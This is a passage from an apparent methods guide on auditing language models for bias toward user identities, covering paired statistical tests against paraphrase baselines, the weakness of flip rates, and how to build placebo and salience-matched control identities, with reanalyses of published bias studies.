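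JSD = ½ Σ P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)] + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂[Q(k)/M(k)]

where each sum runs over all possible answers. The JSD is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when the two versions have no possible answer in common.

Neither measure records whether the edit made "yes" more or less likely. For that, Yang and colleagues use the log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability of "yes". The three measures treat two opposite changes as follows:

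| Measure | "Yes" falls from 80 to 60 per cent | "Yes" rises from 60 to 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | No | No |
| JSD | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Change in log-odds | −0.98 | +0.98 |

To estimate an average effect with a direction, they fit a regression. Let d_i be +1 if the edit to item i changes a man into a woman, and −1 if it changes a woman into a man. Let Δ_i be the log-odds after the identity edit minus the log-odds after the control edit. The model is

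Δ_i = β d_i + ε_i

where ε_i is random variation. The estimate of β is the average of d_i × Δ_i. Suppose that changing one text to female lowers the log-odds by 0.7 and changing another to male raises them by 0.3. The estimate is then (−0.7 − 0.3)/2 = −0.5, so the female version lowers the log-odds by half a unit on average.

### The paired test and its checks

Some questions are close calls, and almost any edit changes the answer. To allow for this, Yang and colleagues compare the two edits on the same item:

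D_i = JSD(original, identity edit) − JSD(original, paraphrase)

They then test whether the average of D_i is greater than zero, using a one-sided paired t-test. The test statistic is

t = D̄ / (s/√N)

where D̄ is the average difference, s is its standard deviation and N is the number of items. For flip rates, they resample the items at random many times, keeping each item's two edits together, and count how often the identity edit's excess disappears. When they run several tests, they apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests.

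They also checked that the method could detect an obvious effect. After swapping the patient's gender, they asked two versions of Llama 3.1, "Is this patient male?" The swap flipped 87 per cent of the smaller model's answers and 96 per cent of the larger model's, exceeding the paraphrase baseline by 84 and 96 points. As a negative check, they asked the same question after making the patient one year older instead. Four of the five measures detected no effect in the smaller model, and the fifth was barely significant, at p = 0.046.

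The positive check is easy to pass, because almost any reasonable test would detect a difference of 84 points. An audit usually looks for a gap of a few points. Yang and colleagues partly addressed this with simulations, in which the JSD detected moderate effects far more often than the flip rate did. But they drew each simulated effect from a bell curve centred on zero, so it was as likely to raise the probability of "yes" as to lower it. The simulations therefore don't estimate how well the test detects an edit that consistently shifts answers in one direction.

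### What changed in the reanalyses

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reported that changes to a patient's gender or writing style influenced models more than they influenced human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 cases, three yes-or-no questions and two Llama 3.1 models (8 billion and 70 billion parameters). They swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added expressions of uncertainty, or made the language more colourful. They compared each edit with matched paraphrases on five measures of change, which gave 120 tests. Five were significant, all for colourful language on the smaller model.

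The rerun baseline would have led to a different conclusion. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the answers differed from the original by more than the model's own randomness could explain. These included gender swaps on two questions for the larger model. Twelve of those 14 failed the paraphrase test. Some of that drop may come from differences in method, since the rerun test used sampled answers while the strongest paraphrase tests used token probabilities and a stricter comparison. Yang and colleagues did not try to separate these causes.

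Yang and colleagues next used DiscrimEval, a set of 70 yes-or-no decisions on matters such as insurance. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), which introduced the set, found that Claude 2.0 was more likely to suggest favourable outcomes for women, non-binary people and non-white people, and less likely to for older people. Yang and colleagues compared a white, 60-year-old man with 14 profiles that each differed from his in race, gender or age. In the larger Llama model, the average shift for a Black applicant was +1.00 in log-odds, enough to turn even odds of a "yes" into 2.7 to 1. Yet none of the 14 contrasts differed significantly from matched paraphrases in either model.

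Yang and colleagues did find an effect of occupational stereotypes that was highly significant when compared with both the paraphrase and the fixed sentence. They gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which cuts the odds by nearly 40 per cent.

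The bias is real, but it would alter few decisions in this task. The larger Qwen3 model usually gave one profession such a high probability that the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. The bias could matter more with biographies for which the model's probabilities are more evenly split.

On the same exam questions, gender swaps flipped 7.4 per cent of a 70-billion-parameter model's answers and paraphrases flipped 6.0 per cent (p = 0.038). The JSD also showed a difference (p = 0.016). Neither result would survive a Bonferroni correction for the four tests on these questions, so the evidence is weak. It is still a reason not to treat the headline comparison, 14.9 against 14.1 per cent, as a general finding about gender and medical questions.

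### When an identity pushes answers one way

Most of these reanalyses tested how much the answers changed but not in which direction, which can hide discrimination. Suppose a model answers "yes" with 50 per cent probability on each of 100 questions. An identity cue lowers this to 40 per cent on every question. A paraphrase lowers it to 40 per cent on half the questions and raises it to 60 per cent on the other half. Both edits have a JSD of 0.007 on every question, so every D_i is zero and the paired test detects no difference. Yet only the cue changes the average probability of a "yes", lowering it by 10 percentage points for the group.

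An audit of emergency triage, where hospitals decide how urgently each patient needs care, found something similar. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.1 on 9,346 pairs of cases. Changing the patient's gender while keeping the name flipped the urgency rating in 11.0 per cent of pairs. Replacing the name with another name typical of the same gender and race flipped it in 9.9 per cent. By flip rate alone, changing the gender had only a slightly larger effect than changing the name.

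When only the gender changed, the woman was rated less urgent in roughly 630 flips and the man in roughly 400, a ratio of 1.57 to 1. The net disadvantage for women was about 2.4 per cent of pairs. When only the name changed, the ratio was 1.02 to 1, though this is harder to interpret because both names suggested the same gender.

Bellibatlu and colleagues derived why flip rates are so insensitive to a small shift. Let p₀ be the probability that the model answers "yes" to the original prompt and p₁ the probability after the edit. If the auditor samples one answer to each, the probability that they differ is

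p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = ½[2p₀(1 − p₀) + 2p₁(1 − p₁)] + (p₁ − p₀)²

The part in square brackets is the sum of the two prompts' rerun flip rates, so half of it is their average. The edit adds the square of its effect to that average. If the edit raises the probability from 30 to 40 per cent, the rerun flip rates are 42 and 48 per cent, which average 45. The expected flip rate between the two prompts is 46 per cent, so a shift of 10 points adds only 1 point.

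Rerunning only the original prompt can also give a baseline that hides a real effect. If an edit raises the probability of one of two possible answers from 70 to 80 per cent, the expected flip rate between the original and edited prompts is 38 per cent, which is lower than the 42 per cent expected between reruns of the original prompt.

Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend McNemar's test to detect a consistent direction of change. It uses only the pairs whose answers differ and tests whether one kind of change, such as "yes" to "no", is more common than the reverse. It can miss an effect if the edit helps a group on some questions and harms it on others, because the changes cancel out. An auditor should therefore report both the amount of change and its direction. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic guidance in India, illustrates the difference. Claude Opus 4.7 had only moderate gaps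 between groups, but it ranked the groups more consistently than any other model tested.

Yang and colleagues recognise the distinction and recommend regression when a researcher expects a particular direction. They used signed tests on only two of the five datasets:

| Dataset | What the edit changed | Result against matched paraphrases | Tested direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (exam questions) | Patient's gender | No excess in the smaller model, slight excess in the larger | No |
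| MedPerturb | Patient's gender or writing style | 5 of 120 tests significant | No |
| DiscrimEval | Applicant's race, gender or age | 0 of 14 contrasts significant | No |
| Q-Pain (pain treatment) | Patient's race | No regression significant in the expected direction | Yes |
| Bias-in-Bios (biographies) | Person's gender | Log-odds of "professor" fell by about 0.5 | Yes |

The exam result could therefore hide a large difference in accuracy. If 100 of the 137 changed answers were right for the man and wrong for the woman, and the other 37 were the reverse, the model would be almost 7 points less accurate for women. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the flip rate does not rule it out.

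The omission matters most for DiscrimEval. In the larger model, all four non-white profiles moved towards "yes", by between 0.69 and 1.00, and the four profiles older than 60 all moved towards "no". These shifts are not independent, because each is calculated by subtracting the same answer for the 60-year-old white man. But an unusual answer for him should also have affected the 50-year-old profile, which moved by only 0.02.

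Yang and colleagues write that their regression applies less directly here, since they compare each profile with a single reference instead of swapping profiles in both directions. They could have used a simpler signed test of whether the changed profile shifted answers further towards "yes" than the paraphrase did, because they had the log-odds for the reference, the changed profile and the paraphrase in every scenario. They report the average shifts but not how much the shifts varied between scenarios, so readers cannot do the test themselves. Their result is good evidence that changing the profile did not move Llama's answers further than rewording did, but it leaves open whether Llama favours some groups.

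### Paraphrases can also push answers one way

A signed test still needs a control, because paraphrase effects do not always average to zero. Q-Pain is a set of 50 cases in which a model decides whether to give a patient pain medication. The original study found racial disparities in GPT-2. When Yang and colleagues repeated the study, 5 of 28 comparisons between groups were significant after correction, and three of those involved higher refusal rates for Asian men. Paraphrasing, however, significantly changed the average probability of refusal in all 28 comparisons before correction and in 18 after it.

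Four of the five significant differences between groups came with a significant paraphrase effect. Yang and colleagues take this to suggest that the apparent racial bias may largely be general sensitivity to the prompt. That inference is weak, because two significant effects can differ in size or direction. A paraphrase that makes refusal more likely does not explain why the model refuses Asian men more often than Hispanic men when both versions use the same template.

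Their regressions on the same cases are more informative because they compare the signed effects directly. With the fixed sentence as the control, changing a White man to an Asian man lowered GPT-2's log-odds of treatment by 0.087, which was significant. With the paraphrase as the control, the difference was only 0.004, so whether there was any evidence of bias depended on the choice of control.

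These regressions tested only for worse treatment of non-White patients. The estimate for Black and White men in GPT-2 was +0.117 in favour of Black patients, with a one-sided p-value of 0.999. A test in the opposite direction would give about 0.001. Yang and colleagues count the result as non-significant, which is correct for their hypothesis but doesn't show that the two groups were treated equally. An auditor without a firm prediction should therefore use a two-sided test. The estimate for the same men was only +0.034 against the fixed sentence, so the paraphrases may have caused much of the difference.

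The biography experiment had a better design for this purpose. Half of the edits changed a man's biography into a woman's, and half did the reverse. If paraphrasing lowers the log-odds of "professor" by the same amount in both halves, its effect cancels out of the estimate of β. Auditors can use this design whenever they can apply a cue in both directions.

### Imperfect paraphrases and small samples

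A paraphrase that changes the meaning makes the baseline too high and can hide a real effect. Replacing "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense" changes only one token, but that token describes the severity of the pain, which is directly relevant to whether the patient needs care. The gender of a person with sore arms is probably less relevant. Matching the number of changed tokens therefore does not ensure that the changes matter equally to the task.

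Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no rewording of a medical case is certain to preserve its meaning, and that this makes their tests conservative. An auditor could reduce the problem by having people check the paraphrases and using several for each item, so that one unlucky choice of words has less influence.

Matching also becomes difficult when the identity edit rewrites much of the text. For edits that changed at most 5 per cent of tokens, 153 of 157 paraphrases came within half a point of the target. For edits that changed more than 20 per cent, only 43 of 196 did, and all the others changed too little. This shortfall should make the style edits look more harmful than they are, so it doesn't explain why most of them failed to beat the baseline. It may have contributed to the five significant results for colourful language, although half of the paraphrases for that edit reached at least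 97 per cent of their target.

The samples were small for detecting modest effects. In MedPerturb, one changed answer moved the flip rate by one percentage point. With 70 scenarios and a threshold of about 0.0036, a DiscrimEval contrast needed a large or very consistent effect to reach significance. In the larger model, 7 of the 14 contrasts had at least one measure with a p-value below 0.05 before correction. If no contrast had an effect, we would expect at most 3.5, even with five measures per contrast. The contrasts share a reference profile, so the excess could be due to chance, but it is a reason to repeat the test with more scenarios.

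### When token probabilities are unavailable

The JSD requires the model's probabilities for each answer, which some companies do not provide. These probabilities can show effects that do not appear in the answers themselves. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, audited models that choose from a list of permitted answers and attach a probability to each. On ambiguous questions about social groups, one commercial model declined to choose a group 99.5 per cent of the time, but the probabilities it gave to the other answers still leaned towards stereotypes.

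Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite earlier work in which the probabilities of a model's first token did not match the answer it then wrote. These probabilities are also of little use for long answers, which may start with the same word whether the advice is good or bad.

An auditor can instead sample many answers to each prompt and compare how often each answer occurs. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) extends this approach to free text. It converts the sampled answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and tests whether editing the prompt changes the distribution of those embeddings. A change in meaning may be neither better nor worse, so an auditor who suspects poorer service would also have to score the answers for quality.

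### Interpreting a null result

A non-significant result against the paraphrase baseline means the audit did not detect a larger change from the identity edit than from rewording, but the true difference may still be large enough to matter. For the smaller model on the exam questions, the difference of 0.8 points and its p-value of 0.272 imply a standard error of roughly 1.3 points, so the data are compatible with gender swaps flipping from about 2 points fewer answers than paraphrases to about 3 points more.

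To conclude that an effect is negligible, an auditor has to choose the largest acceptable difference in advance and show that the data exclude anything larger. Young and Matthews (2026) distinguish negligible differences from undetected ones in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, an audit of 17 models. They found no significant racial or sex differences across the models as a whole. They could exclude any difference larger than one point in pain ratings from 0 to 10. But their first study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions about strong painkillers, so they describe that result as "no detected difference, not proof of none".

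Another approach is to plant a disparity of known size and check whether the audit detects it. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, did this in a study of hiring, lending and medical triage in which only the applicant's name varied. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction, but their measurements tracked the sizes of the planted disparities. This makes the null results more convincing than a positive check with an 84-point effect would, because the planted disparities are closer in size to the effects the audit is meant to detect.

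## How to build a placebo identity

A placebo identity shows how a model reacts to a description of a different user, which a paraphrase does not. It works as a control only if it closely resembles the identity cue and is irrelevant to the task.

In medicine, a placebo pill looks like the drug and lacks only its active ingredient. A trial that compared an injection with a sugar pill couldn't show whether the drug or the needle made patients feel better. An audit has the same weakness if it describes the target identity in a long biography and the placebo identity in three words.

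### A worked example

Suppose that an auditor suspects a model of writing worse code for Muslim users. The task is to write a Python function that returns the second-largest number in a list, and the score is the share of test cases on which the function works. The auditor signals the user's religion in a short biography above the task, written like a note from a chatbot's memory. This invented set has four usable placebos and two bad ones:

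| Condition | What the prompt contains besides the task |
|---|---|
| Target identity | A note above the task: "The user is 34, works in an office and goes to the mosque on Fridays." |
| Placebo | The same note with "cinema" instead of "mosque" |
| Placebo | The same note with "library" |
| Placebo | The same note with "gym" |
| Placebo | The same note with "market" |
| Bad placebo | The same note with "coding club" |
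| Bad placebo | A remark by the user after the task: "I love films!" |

Like the target, all four usable placebos reach the model through a memory note. Other channels include the user's message, earlier conversations and the system prompt. The notes also have the same position, grammar and number of words, and each gives an age, a job and a weekly habit. The auditor should count tokens as well, using the tokeniser of the model under test. If "mosque" is two tokens and "gym" is one, another word may match "mosque" more closely.

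The placebo needs to match the target note in its amount of personal detail, which is easy to overlook. "The user is 34" would be a poor placebo here because the target note would contain two more facts about the user, and a model might react to a fuller biography regardless of its content. Wording needs the same care. *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023), which tested seven models on seven datasets, reports that the results of demographic prompts depended strongly on phrasing, although those prompts asked the model to answer as a member of a group rather than describing the user.

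"Coding club" is a bad placebo because it is relevant to the task. The model might assume the user is a skilled programmer and write better code. The Muslim user's code would then seem unusually bad only because the comparison user had an advantage.

Background that is relevant to the task can greatly improve a model's accuracy. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaDual*, gave Qwen3-8B a description of its user with each of 500 maths problems. The model solved 66.4 per cent of the problems with descriptions picked at random from a large collection, and 77.4 per cent with descriptions that GPT-4o wrote to suit each problem. GPT-4o had seen the problems, so some of the 11-point difference may come from hints in its descriptions, but a placebo that contained hints would mislead an audit just as much as one that contained relevant background.

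"I love films!" is irrelevant to the task, but it differs from the target note in channel, position, length, grammar and amount of detail. Any of these could explain a difference in the scores.

Even the good placebos don't isolate religious belief. Going to a mosque also suggests an ethnicity and a family background, so the notes are not information equivalent.

### Why the channel must match

Two studies from January 2026 compared different ways of signalling that a user belongs to a given group and found that the choice of signal can lead to different conclusions.

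Tonneau and colleagues, who tested Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2, signalled race through first names, explicit statements ("User is a Black male"), earlier conversations, or a translation of the request into African American Vernacular English. Even for the same racial group, the shifts from the no-cue baseline agreed much more closely for some pairs of cues than for others:

| Cues compared | Average correlation of the shifts |
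|---|---|
| Names from one list and names from another | 0.99 |
| Conversations from one dataset and from another | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit statements | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other kinds of cue | about 0.7 |
| Dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |

The direction of the measured bias also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of three tasks and three models, at least one cue favoured Black users and another favoured White users, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Dialect differed most from the other cues, but it can't explain all the reversals, because the gender comparisons did not use it and also showed reversals in eight of nine combinations. Some of the reversals may be small, since most conditions had about a million prompts, enough to make even a slight difference statistically clear.

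In 32 per cent of cases for race and 23 per cent for gender, an auditor who used only one cue would have found a different direction of bias from the one most cues showed. Tonneau and colleagues describe this as misstating the direction, but the direction most cues showed could also be wrong.

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six cues to a user's identity on seven models. Four of the cues were a name or an explicit statement, placed in either the system prompt or the user's message. The other two were earlier conversations, written by either people or language models. The users differed in gender, race or age. The researchers asked 1,666 questions on topics such as health, law, politics and personal disputes, and collected more than 10 million responses.

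The correlations between cues ranged from 0.91 to 0.96, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the cues agreed more closely than in Tonneau and colleagues' study, because Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves instead of the shifts from the baseline. For example, a model might answer "yes" to three questions 10, 50 and 90 per cent of the time. If one cue raises all three figures by 5 points and another lowers them by 5, the cues have opposite effects, but the questions stay in the same order, so the rank correlation between the two sets of answers is 1. A high correlation of this kind mostly reflects differences between the questions.

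Weeber and colleagues' comparison of groups is more informative. They tested whether answers differed between groups in each of 24 combinations of eight tasks and three attributes. The answers differed significantly in 1 combination when names in the system prompt signalled the user's identity, in 9 when conversations written by people did, and in 20 when explicit statements in the user's message did. Only two of those nine combinations showed exactly the same differences with any other cue. Each group had only five human-written conversations, and the researchers did not control their topics, so the differences in these nine combinations could come from what those few people happened to discuss.

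A channel can also shift answers by a large but similar amount for every group. Names in the user's message and conversations written by language models moved answers furthest from the no-cue baseline, although explicit statements revealed more differences between groups. If an auditor put the target name in the user's message and the placebo in the system prompt, the channel's effect would look like an effect of the target identity.

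Similar problems arise when the prompt assigns an identity to the model. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compared nine common ways of doing this, which differed in how they introduced the role (such as "You are" or an interview) and how they conveyed the group (such as "a Hispanic woman" or "Ms. Garcia"). According to Weeber and colleagues' summary, the choice strongly affected stereotyping and how well the answers matched those of human survey respondents.

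Changing one word may be enough to make a placebo for a memory note, but the placebo for an earlier conversation should be another person's conversation of similar length on the same topic. Tonneau and colleagues took some of their conversations from a dataset in which people from different groups had started with the same message, which keeps the topics close. They also found that reading difficulty, based on sentence and word length, predicted the answers in all nine combinations of task and model, so it is worth matching too.

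A placebo is hardest to build for dialect. Tonneau and colleagues compared requests in African American Vernacular English with the originals in Standard American English. Standard American English doesn't mark a user as White the way a name can, but they point out that a dialect associated with White speakers would also suggest a region or a social class. An auditor could add a version in ordinary informal English to measure how much of the effect comes from informality.

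### What a name carries

Names are popular cues because they are short and appear naturally in conversation. They can affect a model through their associations with race, class and age, but also through their frequency and tokenisation, which have nothing to do with the user.

A tokeniser usually keeps a common name whole and splits a rare one into several pieces. A rare name can therefore make the prompt longer, and the model will have seen it less often in training. In English text, names from smaller ethnic groups are often rarer, so a difference that looks like discrimination could partly be a reaction to unfamiliar strings. An auditor can reduce this problem by pairing names with equal token counts and similar frequency. Birth and voter records are a convenient source of frequencies, but a name that many people have may still be rare in the model's training text.

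Using many names reduces the influence of any single one. Tonneau and colleagues took 50 names for each combination of race and gender from each of three lists. The lists barely overlapped, yet the shifts they caused correlated at 0.99, so the result does not depend on a few unusual names. This does not show that the models were reacting to race, because Black and White names also caused nearly the same shifts.

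A model may also fail to infer the group from a name. When Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to infer the user's race, Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified the race of 99 per cent of users whom the prompt described as Black, but only 5 to 11 per cent of those with Black names, depending on the list of names. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 99 per cent and 9 to 36 per cent. If an audit with names finds no difference between groups, the model may treat the groups equally or may have failed to infer them from the names.

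The natural placebo for a name is another name, but every name is associated with some group, so the auditor can use names from several groups that nobody suspects the model of treating differently. An account number in the same kind of note ("User ID is 48213") avoids ethnic associations, but it is a less natural thing to tell a chatbot and gives less information about the user.

### Irrelevant details about the model's persona

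In much of the research on placebo identities, researchers tell the model to answer as a certain kind of person. This method shows whether personal details disturb the model's output, but not how the model treats users with those details.

In *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*, Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model's answers change when the prompt gives it a house number or a favourite programming language, as they can when it gives a nationality. They tested four models with cultural and non-cultural cues, on two datasets in which culture should matter and two in which it should not. The answers of Llama 3, Mistral v0.2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo varied significantly with both kinds of cue on both kinds of dataset. A change after a cultural cue is therefore poor evidence that these three models were using anything they had learned about the culture.

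GPT-4 was the only model tested that did not react to placebos in this way. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that some of the supposedly neutral datasets contained a non-trivial share of culturally sensitive questions. Whether a detail is irrelevant also depends on the task. A favourite programming language is a reasonable placebo for questions about etiquette, but in the coding audit it would have the same fault as the coding club.

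In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o and Claude to rate how offensive or polite short texts were, on a scale from 1 to 5. One prompt told the model that it was a person of a given gender, race, age, occupation and education. The placebo prompt used a very similar sentence and also gave five personal details, but these were a height, a zodiac sign, a house number, something the person enjoys and a favourite colour.

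Schäfer and colleagues measured how far each description moved the ratings from those of prompts with no specific details, ignoring the direction of the change. The placebo averages here follow from their breakdown by attribute:

| Model and task | Average change with demographic details | Average change with placebo details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, offensiveness | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Claude, offensiveness | 0.16 | 0.21 |
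| GPT-4o, politeness | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Claude, politeness | 0.21 | 0.18–0.19 |

A change of 0.24 would result if about one rating in four moved by one point. In three of the four comparisons, the placebo details changed the ratings more than the demographic ones did. An auditor with only the demographic results could have mistaken ordinary sensitivity to added details for an effect of race, gender or age.

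The pattern of changes also matters, because their average size, like a flip rate, ignores direction. An identity that consistently pushes ratings one way can have a real effect even if a placebo causes larger changes that cancel out. When Claude rated politeness, the change grew with the persona's age, from 0.16 for people aged 18 to 24 to 0.26 for those over 65. Schäfer and colleagues saw no comparable pattern among the placebo values and concluded that demographic details had a more systematic effect.

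The evidence for a systematic difference is suggestive at best. Schäfer and colleagues ran each experiment once, without a rerun baseline, so part of each change may be random variation in the model's output. They also judged the placebo patterns by eye. When Claude rated offensiveness, the change was 0.19 or 0.20 for personas up to 180 cm tall and between 0.22 and 0.24 for taller ones. That looks a little like the age pattern, although height should be irrelevant.

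Irrelevant details can affect accuracy too. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told nine open models their name or favourite colour before testing them on 27 tasks covering facts, reasoning and mathematics. The details had a significant effect in 14 to 59 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of detail, and the largest drops in accuracy were almost 30 percentage points. Larger models were not reliably more robust.

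These figures describe the worst case, because Luz de Araujo and colleagues scored each model by the most harmful of 12 names or 6 colours. The lowest of 12 scores will usually be below the baseline even if names have no effect. If each name had an independent 2.5 per cent chance of causing a spurious significant drop, at least one would do so in 26 per cent of tasks. Chance is unlikely to explain everything, though, because a separate regression on all the personas also found that irrelevant details significantly lowered accuracy on average.

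In 3 to 14 per cent of tasks the effect was positive, which on this measure means that the model did better with every irrelevant name or colour than with no persona. An auditor who compared only one name with the no-persona baseline might think that name had a special advantage, even though all the other irrelevant personas also beat the baseline.

### Irrelevant details about the user

Studies that describe the user are closer to an identity audit. Liu and colleagues gave four models randomly chosen user descriptions, which serve as varied placebos, although a few may suit the question by chance. They report that accuracy on factual questions fell by up to 8 per cent compared with no description. This is a drop of about 8 percentage points, from 44.8 to 36.5 per cent, averaged over two general-purpose models on medical research questions.

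Results on the same questions varied widely between models. DeepSeek-R1 lost 10.7 points and Qwen3-30B lost 5.9. Of two models trained for personalisation, one lost 13.2 points and the other gained 1.7. On general-knowledge questions, the two general-purpose models lost only 2 or 3 points. Because the effect varies this much, there is no standard penalty to subtract, as with distractors.

Weeber and colleagues found a comparable loss with demographic cues. They asked models to judge disputes from an online forum and counted an answer as correct if it matched the forum users' verdict. Every kind of cue lowered accuracy, by up to 7 percentage points. They did not include placebo statements, so it is unclear whether demographic information caused the loss or any information about the user would have.

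Commercial chatbots often combine a user profile with memories of earlier conversations, and both can contain an identity. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a factorial design to separate the two, giving 13 models a question alone, with a profile, with retrieved memories, or with both. On standard benchmarks, adding a profile lowered accuracy by up to 4.3 per cent.

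Another model scored the responses from 1 to 5 for how well they avoided unnecessary personal references. In a regression, a profile lowered this score by 2.05 points and memories lowered it by only 0.01. For resistance to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, a profile lowered the score by 2.08 points and memories by 0.56. Together they lowered it by 2.31 points, less than the 2.64-point sum of their separate effects. So an auditor who states an identity in both places can't find the effect of one by subtracting the other's separate effect from the total.

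Wang and colleagues conclude that the profile is the main cause of these problems, but their design may somewhat overstate its importance. A routing step first determined whether a question needed any memories, so some prompts in the memory condition may have contained none. The study also had no placebo profile. Each profile listed ten attributes, including mental health, income and a stated preference, so the results can't distinguish the effect of sensitive information from that of a long biography. A profile with ten mundane facts would help separate them.

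A single profile is not enough. Wang and colleagues repeated 1,000 questions that had already drawn sycophantic answers, this time with 20 different user contexts. For 57.8 per cent of the questions, at least three quarters of the personas led to sycophancy, while only 5.5 per cent had a reaction specific to a few personas. An auditor who had tried one persona could easily have blamed that person's age or job for a reaction that most users would have got.

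The content of a profile still mattered, since reversing the user's stated preference reversed the direction of 94.8 per cent of responses. A placebo should therefore not include an opinion on the subject of the task, even one unrelated to the target identity.

### Whether any identity is neutral

Every personal detail has associations. Golf suggests money, and a home town may suggest an income, an accent, a race or political views. Phrases like "an average user" avoid specific details but leave the model to fill them in, possibly with the kind of person who appears most often in its training text.

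The no-cue baseline has the same problem. When Tonneau and colleagues asked models to infer the race of users who had revealed nothing, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B answered "White" for nearly all of them, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "Unknown". *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), which assigns the identity to the model instead of the user, uses prompts without a profile to test which group's judgements a model matches by default. Schäfer and colleagues also used such prompts and found that GPT-4o and Claude were closer to White raters than to Black raters, by 0.14 to 0.22 points on a five-point scale. Telling the models that they were a person "of any gender, any race, any age" produced much the same result, so a vague identity did not remove the default.

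Even a zodiac sign may not be neutral. Of the 12 signs in Schäfer and colleagues' placebo prompts, Cancer changed the offensiveness ratings most in both models, by 0.29 in GPT-4o and 0.27 in Claude. This might be because cancer is also the name of a disease. It could equally be chance, or the texts paired with that sign may have been harder to rate, which could have affected both models because they seem to have received the same pairs. The politeness ratings showed no such effect.

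The practical remedy is to use several placebos with different associations. Suppose the model's code passes 70 per cent of the tests with "mosque" and between 75 and 77 per cent with "cinema", "library", "gym" and "market". A quirk of one placebo could not explain the gap. If the code also passed only 70 per cent with "library", the auditor would have reason to doubt that the model was reacting to religion. Placebos that share an association are less useful. Golf, sailing, opera and skiing all suggest a wealthy user, so averaging their scores would not remove the effect of apparent wealth.

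Before the audit, the auditor can check for unwanted associations by asking the model to guess the user's age, income and programming experience from each note. If the guesses for one placebo differ greatly from the rest, another word may be better. A placebo that passes this check may still affect the model's answers, because a model can react to text without stating a conclusion about the user. OLMo2-7B never identified a user as Black from African American Vernacular English, yet its answers differed more between that dialect and Standard American English than the other two models' answers did.

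## Matching an identity's salience

Saying that the user goes to the gym or the library is a good placebo for an ordinary identity, but a poor one for a striking identity. "The user is a librarian" has nearly the same form as "The user is a tobacco lobbyist", but a lobbyist is a rarer and more controversial user. A model might therefore reason for longer, hedge more or treat the prompt as a trick, whether or not it is biased against the tobacco industry. It might react the same way to an undertaker. An auditor who used only the librarian as a control could mistake these reactions for bias against the industry.

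A matched-salience control addresses this, but the auditor first has to find out how much each identity stands out and why. At least five properties can make an identity stand out: rarity, recognition, emotional charge, political sensitivity and resemblance to a test prompt. These often occur together. A member of the Islamic State, for instance, would be rare, frightening and politically sensitive as a user, and might look like a tester's invention.

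### Measuring salience before the audit

Each property needs its own measurement and often its own control. The controls here are for the tobacco lobbyist, except in the second row, where the target is a famous person:

| Property | Measurement | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | The probability that the model assigns to the words of the cue | "The user is a falconer" |
| Recognition | What the model can recall when the user asks what it knows about them | Someone equally well known in an unrelated field |
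| Emotional charge | Ratings of how strong a feeling the description arouses | "The user is an undertaker" |
| Political sensitivity | Ratings of how controversial the description is | "The user is a lobbyist for an anti-smoking charity" |
| Suspicion of a test | Mentions of testing in the model's reasoning, or answers to a direct question in a separate session | "The user writes exam questions" |

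Rarity is the easiest to put a number on. If a model assigns probability p to a cue, given the text before it, the cue's surprisal in bits is

s = −log₂ p

Suppose that after "The user is a", the model gives "librarian" a probability of one in a thousand and "tobacco lobbyist" one in a million. Their surprisals are about 10 and 20 bits, so "falconer", at 19 bits, would match "tobacco lobbyist" much more closely than "librarian" does. The surprisal of a cue with several tokens is the sum of the tokens' surprisals, so longer cues tend to score higher, which is another reason to match token counts. If the model's provider does not share probabilities, the auditor can use an open model to get rough estimates.

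Emotional charge needs separate ratings for the strength of a feeling and its direction (approval or disapproval). An undertaker and a tobacco lobbyist might both score 6 out of 9 for strength, even though raters disapprove only of the lobbyist. The control should match the tested identity in strength but can differ in approval, since disapproval may be what the auditor is looking for.

The anti-smoking lobbyist is on the opposite side of the same political dispute as the tobacco lobbyist. If the model favours that side, the difference in how it treats the two will overstate the penalty on the tobacco lobbyist. A second control from an unrelated dispute, such as a campaigner on planning law, would help show which of the two the model treats unusually.

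Few controls match a target on all five properties. The falconer is rare but uncontroversial, and the undertaker has little to do with politics. Using several controls, each matched on a different property, is usually more practical than searching for a perfect one.

### An audit with famous users

In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude, Anthropic's model, behaves differently when its user is a well-known figure in AI. They used separate controls for the user's fame and employer. They worked mostly in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which puts a logged-in user's e-mail address into the prompt. The identity cue was that address, a folder named after the user, and a memory file with the user's name and employer or job.

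The study had 280 identities in four groups of 70:

| Group | Example | Background in the memory file | E-mail domain |
|---|---|---|---|
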